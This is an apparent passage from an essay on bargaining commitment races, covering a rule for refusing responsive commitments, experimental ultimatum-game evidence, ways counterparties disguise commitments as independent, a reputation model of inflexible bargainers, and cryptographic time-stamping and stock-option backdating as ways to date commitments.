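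The Center explains that each side may stick to its unconditional commitment because it worries that the other, on seeing that it will withdraw, will exploit this by making a high demand. Withdrawing from every clash amounts to always giving way after a high opening demand. In the running example, a counterpart that knows you will withdraw and settle for what remains gets 8 by binding itself unconditionally. It would get only 5 if it also attached a promise to withdraw and the two of you then split evenly.

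Under the conditional rule, you withdraw only if the counterpart was not counting on your withdrawal. Two parties whose letters crossed in the post would both withdraw, which is the desired outcome. If a counterpart had read your exception and then demanded 8, the exception would not apply. Assuming perfect checking, the conditional rule therefore keeps the benefit of the simpler exception and prevents counterparts from exploiting it. However, it requires you to know why the counterpart committed, while the simpler exception required you to know only what it had demanded.

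### The symmetry objection

Refusing responsive commitments gets you 5 units instead of 2 only because a counterpart that foresees the refusal doesn't commit. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, doubts that you can count on this. DiGiovanni criticizes the "Fair Policy" of binding yourself to a fair demand and refusing other demands more often the more unfair they are. This policy works well if the counterpart chooses its own policy as the best response to yours. But you decided to refuse unfair demands without waiting to see what the counterpart would demand, because waiting would have let it exploit you. For the same reason, the counterpart can commit to 8 without looking at your policy, expecting that enough people will comply.

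The objection also applies to the conditional rule, because a threatener could adopt the same rule in reverse and back down only from a refusal made independently of its own policy. You adopted your policy of refusing in order to change what people like the threatener demand, so by the threatener's test your refusal isn't independent, and the threatener doesn't back down. Who responded to whom therefore doesn't favor either rule. If yours is better, it must be for another reason, such as that you want 5 and the threatener wants 8.

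Even if you establish beyond doubt that the counterpart committed because it expected people like you to fold, refusing as the rule requires leaves you both with 0. The counterpart hadn't observed you individually when it committed, so your refusal deterred nobody unless it is part of a wider pattern that the counterpart's forecast took into account.

How much damage this does depends on how many counterparts bet blindly. In the hundred encounters, ten counterparts are bound to 8 regardless of your policy. Suppose that k of the other ninety commit to 8 without looking at your policy and the rest respond to it. Under the conditional rule, you get 20 units in total from the ten, nothing from the k, and 5 from each of the rest, for a total of 470 − 5k. That is more than the 200 you would get by always giving way, as long as fewer than 54 of the ninety bet blindly. You could collect another 2k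 by also giving way to the blind bettors, but they are betting that people will give way, and doing so would give the counterparts that now respond to your policy a reason to commit blindly too.

DiGiovanni considers whether k might be close to zero because capable bargainers all settle on the Fair Policy. Since they have to commit before they can talk, this would require nearly all of them to use the same decision procedure and to reason that their own choice of the policy settles the others' choice too. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* gives several reasons for doubt:

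- A party may have to make high-stakes commitments long before it is good at making them, especially if it is in a race.
- Two parties can accept the same decision theory and still decide differently, because they model the problem differently or find different evidence about the other side salient.
- No method of bargaining is best against everyone. Which one does well depends on whom you have met, so parties with different histories can be equally capable and still disagree.

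Being "updateless" does not help either. This roughly means acting on the policy that looked best before you received any information that could weaken your bargaining position. It protects a party from commitments that are foolish by its own standards. But if both parties set aside what they know of each other's demands, they are again playing Chicken without seeing each other's choices, and the more each expects the other to swerve, the more reason it has to go straight. If each expects 70% of counterparts to give way, which is more than the 62.5% needed to make committing worthwhile, both will commit and get 0, even though neither has made a reasoning error.

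### Replies to the objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI and decision theory and one of the people DiGiovanni is answering, thinks agents get into commitment races only if they respond foolishly to committed parties. On his approach, you accept an unfair demand with a probability just low enough that the counterpart doesn't gain by making it. If it demands 8 of 10 units, you accept with probability slightly below 5/8, so it expects slightly less than the 5 units it would get from an even split. This probability doesn't depend on when or why the counterpart committed, so you have nothing to verify. You would treat a rock with a threat painted on it like a person making the same threat, so that people send you fewer rocks.

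The conditional rule removes one reason to race, since a counterpart that understands the policy gains nothing by committing first. It doesn't answer DiGiovanni's concern about a counterpart that hasn't looked at the policy. Such a counterpart can also use the same method against you. Just as you refuse often enough to make its demand unprofitable, it can hold out often enough to make your idea of fairness unprofitable, in the hope that you will adopt its own. DiGiovanni makes a similar point about a party that asks for less because it sees that others will refuse high demands. A party that has committed to a high demand can hope that the others will ask for less for the same reason.

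Yudkowsky has also proposed a way for two parties with different ideas of fairness to avoid a fight. Each starts from the division it considers fair and lists further outcomes, each worse for both sides than the last. The two lists should meet somewhere. Neither party gains by inflating its idea of fairness, because every concession it receives comes with a loss. DiGiovanni accepts that this works once both have agreed to it, but asks whether they would agree. In DiGiovanni's example, an AI system called Clippy refuses. It is confident that its counterpart, Friendly, would back down without the procedure, it doesn't much mind a fight, and it suspects that Friendly will demand more once the procedure has made fighting less damaging.

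Friendly could promise to demand no more than it would have if Clippy had stayed out. But to rely on that promise, Clippy has to verify how Friendly would have behaved with different beliefs, which DiGiovanni expects to be harder than verifying other kinds of commitment. This remedy for the symmetry problem therefore depends on the same sort of fact as the conditional rule does.

The best reply is that the two sides differ, because two demands for 5 are compatible and two demands for 8 are not. A demand for 5 succeeds against anyone who asks for 5 or less, while a demand for 8 succeeds only against someone who will settle for 2. DiGiovanni largely grants this, and doesn't expect aggressive demands to be the norm, because a wider range of agents will accept fair ones. Yudkowsky thinks sufficiently sane agents will not end up in this position. DiGiovanni thinks smart agents will probably avoid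 catastrophic conflict, but considers the arguments for being sure of this overconfident, since some agents may have values or expectations that make an aggressive demand look worth the risk.

The asymmetry seems enough to justify a policy of refusing responsive commitments in most settings. It does not show that refusal is safe against a particular counterpart that no longer looks at one's policy. It also does not help when the parties disagree about which division is fair, as when one demands the Nash division and the other the Kalai–Smorodinsky division, because each then believes that the asymmetry is in its own favour.

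### Whether people already follow such a rule

Experimental economists have tested something close to the conditional rule with the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money. The other, the responder, accepts or rejects the division, and if the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. Responders often reject small offers, although a responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount. Two experiments examined whether they reject these offers because of their size or because of how they came about.

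Sally Blount (1995), in *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair*, asked people for the smallest share of $10 that they would accept. Some believed that another participant, who would keep the rest, had chosen the division. Others believed that a third party with nothing to gain had chosen it, or that a chance device had set it. The average minimum was nearly $3 from the interested participant, about $2 from the third party and a little over $1 from the chance device. A chance device's division doesn't depend on the recipient's policy, so someone following the conditional rule would accept any amount it produced. People's minimums fell most of the way to zero but didn't reach it.

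Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, kept a human proposer and ran four games. In each game the proposer could keep 8 of 10 points and give the responder 2, and only the alternative to that offer differed.

| The proposer's alternative to keeping 8 and giving 2 | Responders who rejected the 8–2 division |
|---|---|
| Keep 5, give 5 | 44% |
| Keep 2, give 8 | 27% |
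| None (8–2 was the only division) | 18% |
| Keep 10, give nothing | 9% |

Responders always chose between 2 points and none, yet they rejected the offer almost five times as often when the proposer could have split evenly as when the proposer's alternative was to give nothing. The 44% rejection rate in the first case is also high enough to deter proposers from keeping 8. If responders accept even splits, a proposer who keeps 8 averages about 4.5 points at that rate, which is less than the 5 from splitting evenly. The break-even rejection rate is 37.5%, the same as in Yudkowsky's policy. The 18% of responders who refused when the proposer had no choice gave up 2 points without deterring anyone.

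So people do pay attention to where a demand came from, roughly as the conditional rule requires, but they are probably not following the rule itself. Both experiments varied whether somebody had chosen the bad offer and what the alternatives were, but neither varied whether the proposer had chosen it because he expected the responder to accept. A proposer who always demands as much as he can, without considering how the responder will reply, has made an independent demand, so under the conditional rule you would give way to him. Responders who are angry at greed would refuse him just as readily as they would refuse a proposer who had studied them and guessed that they would give in.

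## How a responsive commitment can be made to look independent

The experimenters told the responders in those experiments who had chosen the division and what the alternatives were. Outside such experiments, you learn these things mostly from the counterpart, which gets 8 units instead of 5 if you believe it chose its demand independently of your policy. It can tell the truth about being bound, which you can check, and mislead you only about why it bound itself.

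### Six disguises

The crudest way to disguise a responsive commitment is to backdate it. Suppose a counterpart learns in March that you give way to parties that bound themselves before they knew of you. It signs a charter in April and dates it January. The paper or the surrounding files may expose the forgery, but the best evidence is often how the counterpart behaved between those dates. If the charter had been in force since January, the counterpart would have demanded 8 in any February deal, so an even split that month suggests backdating. This check doesn't work if the counterpart made no deals in that period.

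A notary can confirm when a charter was signed, but a counterpart can still choose its demand later without forging anything. In January it signs four charters, which demand 5, 6, 7 and 8, and lodges each with a different notary. In April, once it has seen who you are, it produces the one that suits it. To discover this, you would have to find the other three notaries.

A party can also send a delegate who knows nothing about you, like a clerk with no authority to give refunds. The evidence that the commitment responds to your policy is then in the delegate's instructions and in how the party chose him. Potters and Yang (2019) quote Schelling's remark that "it may also be rational for a rational player to select irrational agents."

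The choice of delegate matters because delegates aren't tough by nature. *Delegated Trust* (Fershtman, 2007) describes an experiment in which one student could send money to another, and the experimenters tripled whatever he sent. Recipients who decided for themselves returned an average of 25% of the money. When a neutral agent on a fixed fee decided for them, the agent returned an average of 56%. The groups were small (10 pairs without an agent and 15 with one), but the difference was statistically significant. An employer who wants an immovable delegate therefore has to find one, pay him to be immovable or withhold authority from him, and somebody had a reason for doing so. There is little evidence connecting that reason to you when the employer gives all its delegates the same instructions, because nothing in them is specific to you.

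Another disguise is to write a narrow aim as a general principle. For example, a company resolves to take 80% of every joint venture north of the river, where you are the only possible partner. You can list the cases that the principle covers and ask what it has cost the company in those that don't involve you. A more convincing disguise costs the company more. If each venture is worth 10 units and the principle also covers four firms that always refuse such terms, the company gives up an even split of 5 units with each of them, or 20 units, to gain 3 from you. A company's record of keeping to its principle at a loss is therefore good evidence of independence. A broad principle that has never cost anything is much weaker evidence, since the company may have expected everybody it covers to give way.

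A party can disguise a responsive commitment by cultivating a stubborn temperament, or by building a successor that truly wants 8 and would rather have nothing than take less. The successor may not know why it wants 8. The commenter on *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* who held that refusing a rock punishes the decision to become one said the same of "utility monsters", beings that get far more out of any resource than others do. The sign of such a disguise is a break in conduct, as when a party that used to split evenly stops doing so around the time it starts dealing with people like you. But a new successor has no past conduct to compare, and its maker may no longer be around to question.

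The post expresses doubt that this could work for anyone with real power. Turning into a rock helps only if other parties learn of the change before they bind themselves, and they can avoid looking until afterward. This gives some protection to a party that has bound itself to refuse every unfair demand, but not to one that follows the conditional rule, because that rule makes an exception for exactly these rocks.

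A counterpart can make its commitment look independent without lying by deliberately not learning about you, while still expecting people to give way. You can look for an inquiry it would normally make but didn't. If a bank runs credit checks on every partner except you, or tells its staff not to open your file, it has probably thought about how the file would affect its position. If the bank never checks anyone, there will be no such evidence.

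Finally, the maker can destroy the record of how it reached its decision, for example by keeping the charter but not the minutes of the meeting that adopted it. A gap in otherwise complete files is suspicious, but fires and office moves also destroy minutes, and a firm that shreds everything after a year can cite that policy as an innocent explanation. Destruction is most useful combined with the other disguises, because it removes evidence of them, such as the instructions to the delegate or the memo about not opening your file.

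### Delegates in the laboratory

Delegation is the disguise that has been studied experimentally. In *Strategic delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) had proposers in an ultimatum game make offers through a delegate. The delegate could not serve as a commitment device, so a responder who cared only about money had no more reason to accept a low offer from the delegate than from the proposer. Proposers still got a larger share when they used a delegate, whether delegation was required or optional. But responders who used a delegate without the proposer observing it got a smaller share, because proposers expected the delegate to be more willing to accept tough offers.

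Fershtman gives two possible explanations for the proposers' gain. Responders may accept a poor offer more easily when it comes from a third party, or they may avoid refusing because a refusal also punishes the delegate. Only the first resembles a successful disguise, since a responder who spares the delegate may know who is behind the offer. In both cases, proposers profit by paying their delegates to make tough offers, and the follower of the conditional rule should judge the proposer who set the pay.

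Sutan and Vranceanu added the possibility of deceit in *Lying about Delegation*. They ran sessions with 255 participants in Dijon in late 2014. A proposer had 200 units to distribute. He could let a delegate choose between two offers, choose the high offer himself and admit it, or choose the low offer himself and claim the delegate had chosen it. The delegate's pay came out of the 200 units, and everyone knew the possible payoffs.

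| What happened | Proposer | Delegate | Responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate chose the low offer | 140 | 30 | 30 |
| Delegate chose the high offer | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Proposer chose the high offer and admitted it | 120 | 0 | 80 |
| Proposer chose the low offer and blamed the delegate | 160 | 10 | 30 |

A responder who saw an offer of 30 and the message "delegated" could not tell the first row from the last. A significant number of proposers lied, and on average the liars earned more than proposers did when the rules forbade lying. Responders accepted poor offers more readily in the version that permitted lies, and most readily when delegates could refuse to be the scapegoat, which 20% of them did. That last result makes some sense, because a claim to have delegated is a little more believable if the supposed delegate could have refused.

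The liars depended on the honest proposers, who admitted to choosing the offer when lying would have paid them more. If every proposer had been willing to lie, responders would have learned nothing from the message. The experiment did not test a proposer who openly chose the low offer, since those who admitted choosing could offer only 80. It also used students and small sums. Still, an uncheckable statement about who had decided seems to have been enough to change what people accepted. Any disguise that needs a second person has a further weakness, since that person may refuse to help, as some scapegoats did, or may talk about it later.

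### Boulders that somebody made

Yudkowsky's approach of treating a painted rock like a person who makes the same threat would avoid the problem, because it ignores what goes on inside the counterpart. But you do swerve for boulders and charging animals, so other agents have an incentive to make themselves look like part of nature, or to avoid ever thinking about others in detail.

Defenders of the approach answer that you should not swerve for a boulder that somebody created to influence you. If an agent turned itself into a boulder because it expected some agents to swerve, its boulder is a threat, even if it never tried to predict you in particular. You swerve for natural boulders because nobody set them rolling to influence you. Similarly, you pay your rent because you are sure that nobody reshaped the landlord's preferences to make eviction look like his natural choice. Another defender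 asks whether any agent stands to gain from your giving way. By that test, an agent that becomes a rock for a single encounter and profits afterwards still counts as an agent.

This answer is right about what to do once you know where the boulder came from. But the objection was that agents would take care to hide its origin, and the answer applies only if they have failed, as in the example where the tenant is sure about the landlord. Asking who gains does help, because nobody gains when you swerve for a rockfall. If somebody collects 8 units when you give way, you know whose decision to examine, but you still don't know why they made it. The heirs of founders who wrote a charter a century ago also collect the 8 units, so gaining from a commitment doesn't show that it was a response to your policy.

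Some defenders concede part of this. They suggest that if agents can turn into animals and you can't tell which animals used to be agents, you should sometimes stand your ground with a tranquilliser gun. Others say that a smarter party can probably fool you whichever decision theory you use, so you should limit how much of your information it controls. That is good advice, but it means that the difficulty is now finding out the facts rather than choosing a policy.

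### When most rocks are opportunists

A comment on *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* gives a more hopeful reply to the boulder objection. Suppose decision-makers learn to turn into rocks and conceal their origins perfectly. Each relies on the prediction that others will take its rock for an innocent one. But if most rocks in circulation are the remains of unfair decision-makers, everybody can work that out without knowing where any particular rock came from. People then refuse all rocks, and the trick stops working. The commenter calls such predictions "anti-inductive", meaning that they become less accurate the more people exploit them.

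Of the same hundred counterparts, ten are independent and bound to 8. Some of the other ninety pose as members of that group, and the rest split evenly. Suppose you give way to everyone who looks independent.

| Counterparts in disguise | Counterparts that look independent | Chance that one of these is independent | Your total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100% | 470 |
| 7 | 17 | 59% | 449 |
| 30 | 40 | 25% | 380 |
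| 90 | 100 | 10% | 200 |

Refusing everyone who demands 8 still earns 450 if counterparts know about the policy. It therefore becomes the better policy once seven counterparts disguise responsive commitments as independent, even though most of the counterparts that look independent at that point are really independent.

Refusal helps only by changing what counterparts do beforehand, so the reply works only if counterparts can learn about the suspicion or foresee it. That is easy to imagine in a market with thousands of deals a year. When two parties meet once over something enormous, there are no past rocks to learn from, and the first disguise may be the only one that matters. Refusal then deters a disguiser only if it expects you to become suspicious by reasoning alone, without having seen anyone deceived. I expect sophisticated parties to work this out in time and others to work it out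 too late. If suspicion drives the opportunists out, most of the remaining rocks are innocent again, so trusting them becomes tempting and disguise may return.

Blanket suspicion hurts the ten independent counterparts most. Each would have had 8 units and now gets none, so they have the most to gain from better evidence. That evidence helps more when more of them can produce it. Suppose there are thirty disguised counterparts, and that nine of the ten independent ones can show genuine minutes from when they committed, which no disguised one can. A counterpart without minutes then has only a 1 in 31 chance of being independent. If only two of the ten kept their minutes, the chance is 8 in 38, or 21%, which is close to the 25% from before you asked. Destroying the record is therefore a better disguise when fewer honest parties keep records.

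### Imitating the inflexible

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) presents a formal economic model of nearly the same problem. Two parties divide a pie, and each is either inflexible or flexible. An inflexible party always demands a fixed share, accepts that share or more, and rejects anything less. A flexible party wants as much as it can get and may pretend to be inflexible. Each party knows the other's valuations and costs, and is uncertain only about whether the other is really inflexible.

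A flexible party has two reasons to pretend to be inflexible. First, a party that reveals its flexibility while the other may still be inflexible ends up accepting the other's demand almost at once, as Abreu and Gul prove for bargaining in which both sides can make offers frequently. A flexible party therefore can't safely break a deadlock by proposing an even split. Second, the other party might also be pretending and might give way first. The result is a war of attrition, in which each side holds out and hopes that the other will give in.

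Let a_i and a_j be the shares that parties i and j demand, which add up to more than 1, and let r_j be party j's discount rate, the rate at which a payoff loses value to j as it recedes into the future. Suppose party j is considering whether to give way now or hold out for one more short moment, of length dt. If it gives way, it gets 1 − a_i, which is what i's demand leaves. Holding out delays that payoff, which costs j

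r_j(1 − a_i) dt.

During that moment, i might give way. Write λ_i for the rate at which i does so, so that the chance is λ_i dt. If it happens, j gets a_j instead of 1 − a_i and gains the difference, a_i + a_j − 1. The expected benefit of holding out is therefore

λ_i(a_i + a_j − 1) dt.

If the cost were larger than the benefit, j would give way immediately, and if it were smaller, j would not give way yet. In equilibrium flexible parties give way at unpredictable times, and j will do this only if it is indifferent between the two options. Setting the cost equal to the benefit gives

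λ_i = r_j(1 − a_i)/(a_i + a_j − 1).

Party i's rate of giving way depends on j's impatience, not on i's own. The more impatient j is, the more often i must give way to make waiting worthwhile for j.

Suppose each party demands 6 of the 10 units, so that a_i = a_j = 0.6, and each has a discount rate of 0.1 per period and a 10% chance of being inflexible. Each party then gives way at a rate of 0.1 × 0.4/0.2 = 0.2, or a chance of roughly 20% per period. The probability that a party is still holding out after t periods is e^(−0.2t). Since inflexible parties never give way, they make up a growing proportion of those still holding out.

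| Periods of deadlock | Chance that a party would still be holding out | Chance that such a party is inflexible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% |
| 5 | 37% | 27% |
| 8 | 20% | 50% |
| 10 | 14% | 74% |
| 11.5 | 10% | 100% |

After about 11.5 periods (−ln(0.1)/0.2), every flexible party has given way, so any party still holding out must be inflexible. Both parties must reach this point at the same time. If your counterpart reached it first, you would know that it was inflexible and would give way at once. A flexible counterpart would foresee this and hold out just beforehand, which contradicts the steady rate of giving way. Half of all deadlocks end within about 1.7 periods, and the 1% (0.1 × 0.1) in which both parties are inflexible never end.

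The deadlock still wastes an average of more than 2 of the 10 units, even though 81% of these meetings are between two flexible parties that could have split evenly on the first day. On average, a flexible party gets only 4 units, which is what it would get by giving way at the start, and an inflexible party gets less. Making inflexible parties rarer doesn't help in this symmetric case. If only 1% were inflexible, a flexible party would still average 4 units, and the longest deadlock would last 23 periods.

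When the parties differ, the one whose time to certainty is longer is the weaker, and it must sometimes give way at the outset. Levin (2006), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, a set of lecture notes named after the paper, gives the probability that the weaker party i does so. If z_i and z_j are the chances that each party is inflexible, it is

1 − z_i/z_j^(λ_i/λ_j).

This formula gives the value of a disguise. Suppose you both demand 6 units, there is a 10% chance that you are inflexible, and the counterpart has persuaded you that there is a 40% chance that it is inflexible. You then give way at once with a probability of 1 − 0.1/0.4, or 75%. Changing your belief alone raises a flexible counterpart's expected payoff from 4 units to 5.5.

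Demanding too much hurts the imitator, though. Suppose you demand 6 and the counterpart 8, and each of you has a 10% chance of being inflexible. The counterpart is the weaker party because its demand leaves you so little that you lose little by waiting. It gives way at once 68% of the time and expects 4 units, while you expect about 4.7. Abreu and Gul show that if inflexible types come with a wide range of demands, and the chance of meeting any of them shrinks towards zero, delay and waste disappear. Equally patient parties then split evenly, and otherwise the more patient party gets more. A few truly inflexible parties need not ruin bargaining, provided that flexible parties can choose which inflexible type to imitate and don't all choose the same one.

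The conditional rule's problem is harder than the model suggests. The imitators in the model only pretend to be bound, so a long enough wait exposes them. But a counterpart that studied you and then irrevocably bound itself to 8 will hold out forever, just as the one with the old charter will. By waiting, you can learn that a party is bound, but not why it bound itself.

The model also fixes the number of inflexible parties in advance. Its flexible parties give way to anyone who proves to be inflexible, regardless of how they became so. A party that could make itself inflexible would therefore gain by doing it, which brings back the commitment race.

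## Finding out when a commitment was made

By waiting, you can learn that a counterpart is bound, but not whether it committed in January, before it had heard of you, or in April, after studying you. A date that neither side can falsify distinguishes the two cases and exposes backdating. Cryptographers have known since the early 1990s how to produce such a date without trusting the document's author or even the service that dates it.

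### Stamping a text

The basic tool is a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short, random-looking string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, always gives 64 characters. Anyone can compute a hash quickly, but nobody can feasibly find two different texts with the same one. Changing an 8 to a 7 in a charter produces an entirely different hash. If you received a hash in January and the counterpart shows you a charter in April, you can hash the charter yourself. If the two hashes match, the charter is identical to the January text.

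A hash also keeps the text secret, as long as nobody can guess the text. If the demand is a whole number from 1 to 10, you could hash "we demand 1", "we demand 2" and so on until you found a match. The maker prevents this by adding a long random string to the text before hashing it, and later reveals both.

Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, used hashes to date computer files. Inventors had long proved when they had an idea by making daily entries in a notebook with numbered, sewn-in pages and having a notary stamp it regularly. Tampering leaves traces in a bound notebook but need not in a computer file. A service could keep a copy of the file and note the date, but it could then read the file, lose it, or misdate it as a favor to someone.

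Sending the service only a hash solves the first two problems. The service adds the date and time, attaches a digital signature (a mark that only it can produce and anyone can check) and returns the result to the client, so it doesn't have to store anything. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), an internet standard usually called RFC 3161, specifies the format of these requests and responses and the security requirements for the authority that issues the stamps. A signature alone does not solve the third problem, because a dishonest service can sign any date.

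Haber and Stornetta's solution was to chain the certificates together. The certificate for the nth request is

C_n = (n, t_n, id_n, y_n, L_n),

where t_n is the time, id_n identifies the client, y_n is the hash that the client sent, and L_n is linking information copied from the request before:

L_n = (t_{n−1}, id_{n−1}, y_{n−1}, H(L_{n−1})).

Each certificate depends on all the earlier ones through H, another hash function. The service also tells each client who made the next request. If you doubt a stamp, you can ask the next client for its certificate, which should contain the hash you are checking. You can then ask the client after that, and so on.

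A counterpart can't backdate an April charter to January just by bribing the service, because other clients already hold the January certificates, and those don't contain the charter's hash. The service can't give a charter a future date either, because the certificate would have to contain requests that nobody has made yet. The one remaining fraud is to invent a chain of false clients long enough that even the most suspicious checker would give up before reaching the end.

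Publishing the latest hash in a newspaper prevents this, because a forger would have to alter every surviving copy to insert a false entry. The company Surety has used the scheme since 1995, and Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020) shows Haber in 2018 with the current hash circled in a copy of the New York Times.

Haber and Stornetta also designed a scheme that needs no central service. The document's hash determines, in a way that looks random, which k other clients must sign and date it. A forger has to keep altering the document until the hash selects only accomplices. If one client in ten is corrupt and ten must sign, the forger can expect to need about 10 billion attempts. Even if nine in ten were corrupt, requiring 500 signatures would raise the expected number to nearly 10^23.

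All of this depends on the hash function. The maker of a commitment could benefit from finding two charters with the same hash, one with a demand of 5 and the other with a demand of 8, because a single stamp would then cover both. A verifier should therefore accept only a standard function that the maker didn't choose. If somebody breaks that function years later, every stamp that used it comes into doubt. Holders can avoid this by having the old certificate stamped under a newer function before the old one fails, which matters for a charter meant to bind for decades.

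Blockchains now serve the same purpose. A blockchain is a public record, grouped into blocks, that many computers hold in common and nobody can rewrite unnoticed. It is good evidence that an entry existed by a certain time, but the order of entries within a block is much weaker evidence of who acted first. The producer of a block sees the waiting entries and chooses their order. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes how block producers simulate the effects of other people's transactions and insert their own just before or after them for profit. If you and the counterpart both submit demands for 8 and the counterpart is producing the block, its demand can appear first even though it wrote the demand after reading yours. Submitting only hashes removes most of this advantage, because the counterpart can't read your demand when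 it orders the block.

### The earliest and latest possible dates

A stamp shows only that a text existed by a certain date. The text could be much older, so Haber and Stornetta say that a stamp is generally evidence that a document has not been backdated. To show that a text is no older than a certain date, its writer includes something that nobody could have known before then, such as that week's winning lottery numbers or the latest hash from the newspaper. A headline about the opening of parliament wouldn't work, because anyone could have predicted it.

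Let a be the date when the included value became public and b the date when a public record first covered the text's hash. Together, the two methods show that the maker finished the text between a and b. Let c be the first date on which the maker could have learned about your policy.

- If b is earlier than c, the maker finished the text before it could have learned about your policy.
- If a is later than c, the maker could have known your policy when it finished the text.
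- If c falls between a and b, the dates don't settle the matter.

In the running example, suppose that a time-stamping service prints its latest hash in a newspaper every Monday.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 January | The newspaper prints the service's hash. |
| 9 January | The counterpart completes a charter that binds it to demand 8 of every 10 units, and copies the printed hash into the text. |
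| 10 January | The counterpart sends the charter's hash to the service. |
| 13 January | The newspaper prints a new hash, which depends on every request since 6 January. |
| 3 February | You start your business and announce how you respond to demands. |
| 18 March | The counterpart contacts you for the first time. |
| 2 April | The counterpart shows you the charter and demands 8. |

In April you hash the charter, check that the result is in the certificate, and follow the chain to the hash printed on 13 January. The charter also contains the hash of 6 January. If you trust the service, you know the charter existed by 10 January. If you trust only the newspaper, you know the counterpart finished it between 6 and 13 January, three weeks before your announcement.

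Suppose instead that the counterpart wrote the charter on 20 March, after studying you, and dated it 9 January. It could still copy in the hash of 6 January from an old newspaper, but the first printed hash that covers the charter would be that of 24 March. This doesn't prove that the January date is false, because an honest counterpart that wrote its charter in January and had it stamped only in March would have the same evidence. A hash copied into the charter is more useful when it is recent. If the charter contained the hash of 24 March, you would know that the counterpart finished the text after contacting you.

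A counterpart that responded to your policy has no reason to include a recent value, so you will usually see one only if the rules of the record require it. The same applies when two parties dispute who committed first. You can show that one text preceded another only if the latest possible date of the first is earlier than the earliest possible date of the second. Parties that haven't yet committed can avoid the dispute by sealing their demands and opening them together.

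### Backdated stock options

Many American companies falsified the dates of stock option grants in the 1990s and early 2000s, and researchers found out without seeing any of the forged paperwork. A stock option gives an executive the right to buy shares at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day the company grants the option. If a share costs $50 in June, when the board decides on the grant, but cost $40 in March, the board can give the executive an extra $10 a share by writing a March date on the grant. Companies usually didn't report grants until months later, so outsiders couldn't check the dates.

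A single document can't show that a grant date was chosen with hindsight, because an honestly dated grant can also fall on a day when the price is low. But if many companies choose their dates with hindsight, share prices will tend to fall before the stated date and rise after it. Lie (2004), in *On the timing of CEO stock option awards*, examined 5,977 grants to chief executives between 1992 and 2002. Around the 1,668 he could identify as not following an annual schedule, shares did about 3% worse than expected over the thirty trading days before the grant, then about 2% better than expected over the next ten days and almost another 2% better over the twenty after that.

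This pattern could also have arisen if executives knew that good news was coming and arranged for the company to grant their options just before it. Lie therefore looked at the part of each share's return that followed from movements in the whole market, and found that it too was unusually low before the grants and unusually high afterwards. Backdating explains this better than inside knowledge of one company, because an executive who picks a grant date in retrospect already knows how the market moved. Lie acknowledged that insiders might have some ability to forecast the market, and that his method could show backdating overall but not which firms did it.

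A change in the law provided a better test by requiring executives, from 29 August 2002, to report a grant within two business days. Heron and Lie (2006), in *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?*, compared grants by large companies before and after the change. Before it, shares fell 5.6% relative to expectations in the thirty days leading up to a grant and rose 3.7% in the thirty days after. Under the new rule, the fall and the rise were each 1.0%. Grants reported within one day showed no pattern, and the pattern grew stronger the longer the delay. The scandals at Enron and other companies had also made investors more watchful, but that doesn't explain why the pattern depended on the delay.

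Heron and Lie (2009), in *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated*, then estimated how common the practice was. If dates are honest, a share should do worse after the grant than before it about half the time. Assume that it always does better after a manipulated grant. If a fraction p of grants are manipulated, the fraction q in which the share does worse afterwards is

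q = 0.5(1 − p), so p = 1 − 2q.

Among 39,888 grants between 1996 and 2005, shares did worse after the grant than before it in about 43%, which gives an estimate that 13.6% of the grants were manipulated. About 29% of the 7,774 companies had manipulated at least one grant. The table covers the grants most open to abuse, which were made at the market price and on no regular schedule.

| Grants | Estimated share manipulated |
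|---|---|
| Before the two-day rule | 23.0% |
| After the rule, all | 10.0% |
| After the rule, reported on time | 7.0% |
| After the rule, reported late | 19.9% |

Of all grants that companies reported within a day, an estimated 0.3% were manipulated. Some of the manipulation in these figures may not be backdating, since companies can also grant options just before good news, but the near-zero figure suggests that most of it was. A grant that a board decides on today and dates three weeks ago is bound to be reported late, so the gap between on-time and late reports doesn't show that late reporting causes cheating.

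For commitments, the date that matters is therefore when somebody outside the counterpart's control first recorded the charter. The longer the gap between that date and the date on the charter, the more opportunity there was to choose the earlier date with hindsight. A gap doesn't prove fraud, though. In the first four months of the two-day rule, companies reported only 66% of grants on time, and it seems unlikely that all the rest were dishonest.

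The statistical method is harder to transfer because it needed thousands of grants and a share price that no company could revise afterwards. You could try something similar on a counterpart that has made many deals, by checking how often its "old" principles required the most that each partner would accept. If the principles had been chosen independently of the partners, they would sometimes require too much and lose the deal, and sometimes require less than the partner would have accepted. This check doesn't work on a single counterpart with a single charter, because one case can't show a pattern.

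### Ten sealed demands

A counterpart can prepare several charters in advance and show you only the one that suits it, and this is easier with hashes than with notaries. In January it has the hashes of ten charters timestamped, one for each demand from 1 to 10, with a random string in each charter. In April it shows you the charter for 7 if you look too firm to accept 8, and the charter for 8 otherwise, then deletes the rest. You have no other notaries to track down, and the other nine hashes can stay in a public record because nobody can tell what they are or whose they are.

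The notebook with numbered pages suggests a remedy, since an inventor can't tear out a failed entry without leaving a gap. Haber and Stornetta propose that companies add the hash of each day's documents to a log and have the log stamped, which would also reveal whether somebody had later destroyed a document. For commitments, the equivalent is a public log that gives each party one slot and shows everyone whether and when it was filled. You then give weight only to the text in the slot, and treat a counterpart that won't open its slot as having no commitment.

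The log's rules have to stop a party from registering under ten names to get ten slots. This is a serious problem with software agents, and Sun and colleagues doubt that identity checks are a practical safeguard. The log could tie each slot to something expensive to duplicate, such as a large deposit. A party could also fill its slot with one hash that covers ten charters and later show you only one of them, so the rules must require it to open the whole entry. If the entry contains ten demands, or one charter that demands 8 from soft bargainers and 5 from firm ones, you can see that the demand depended on you.

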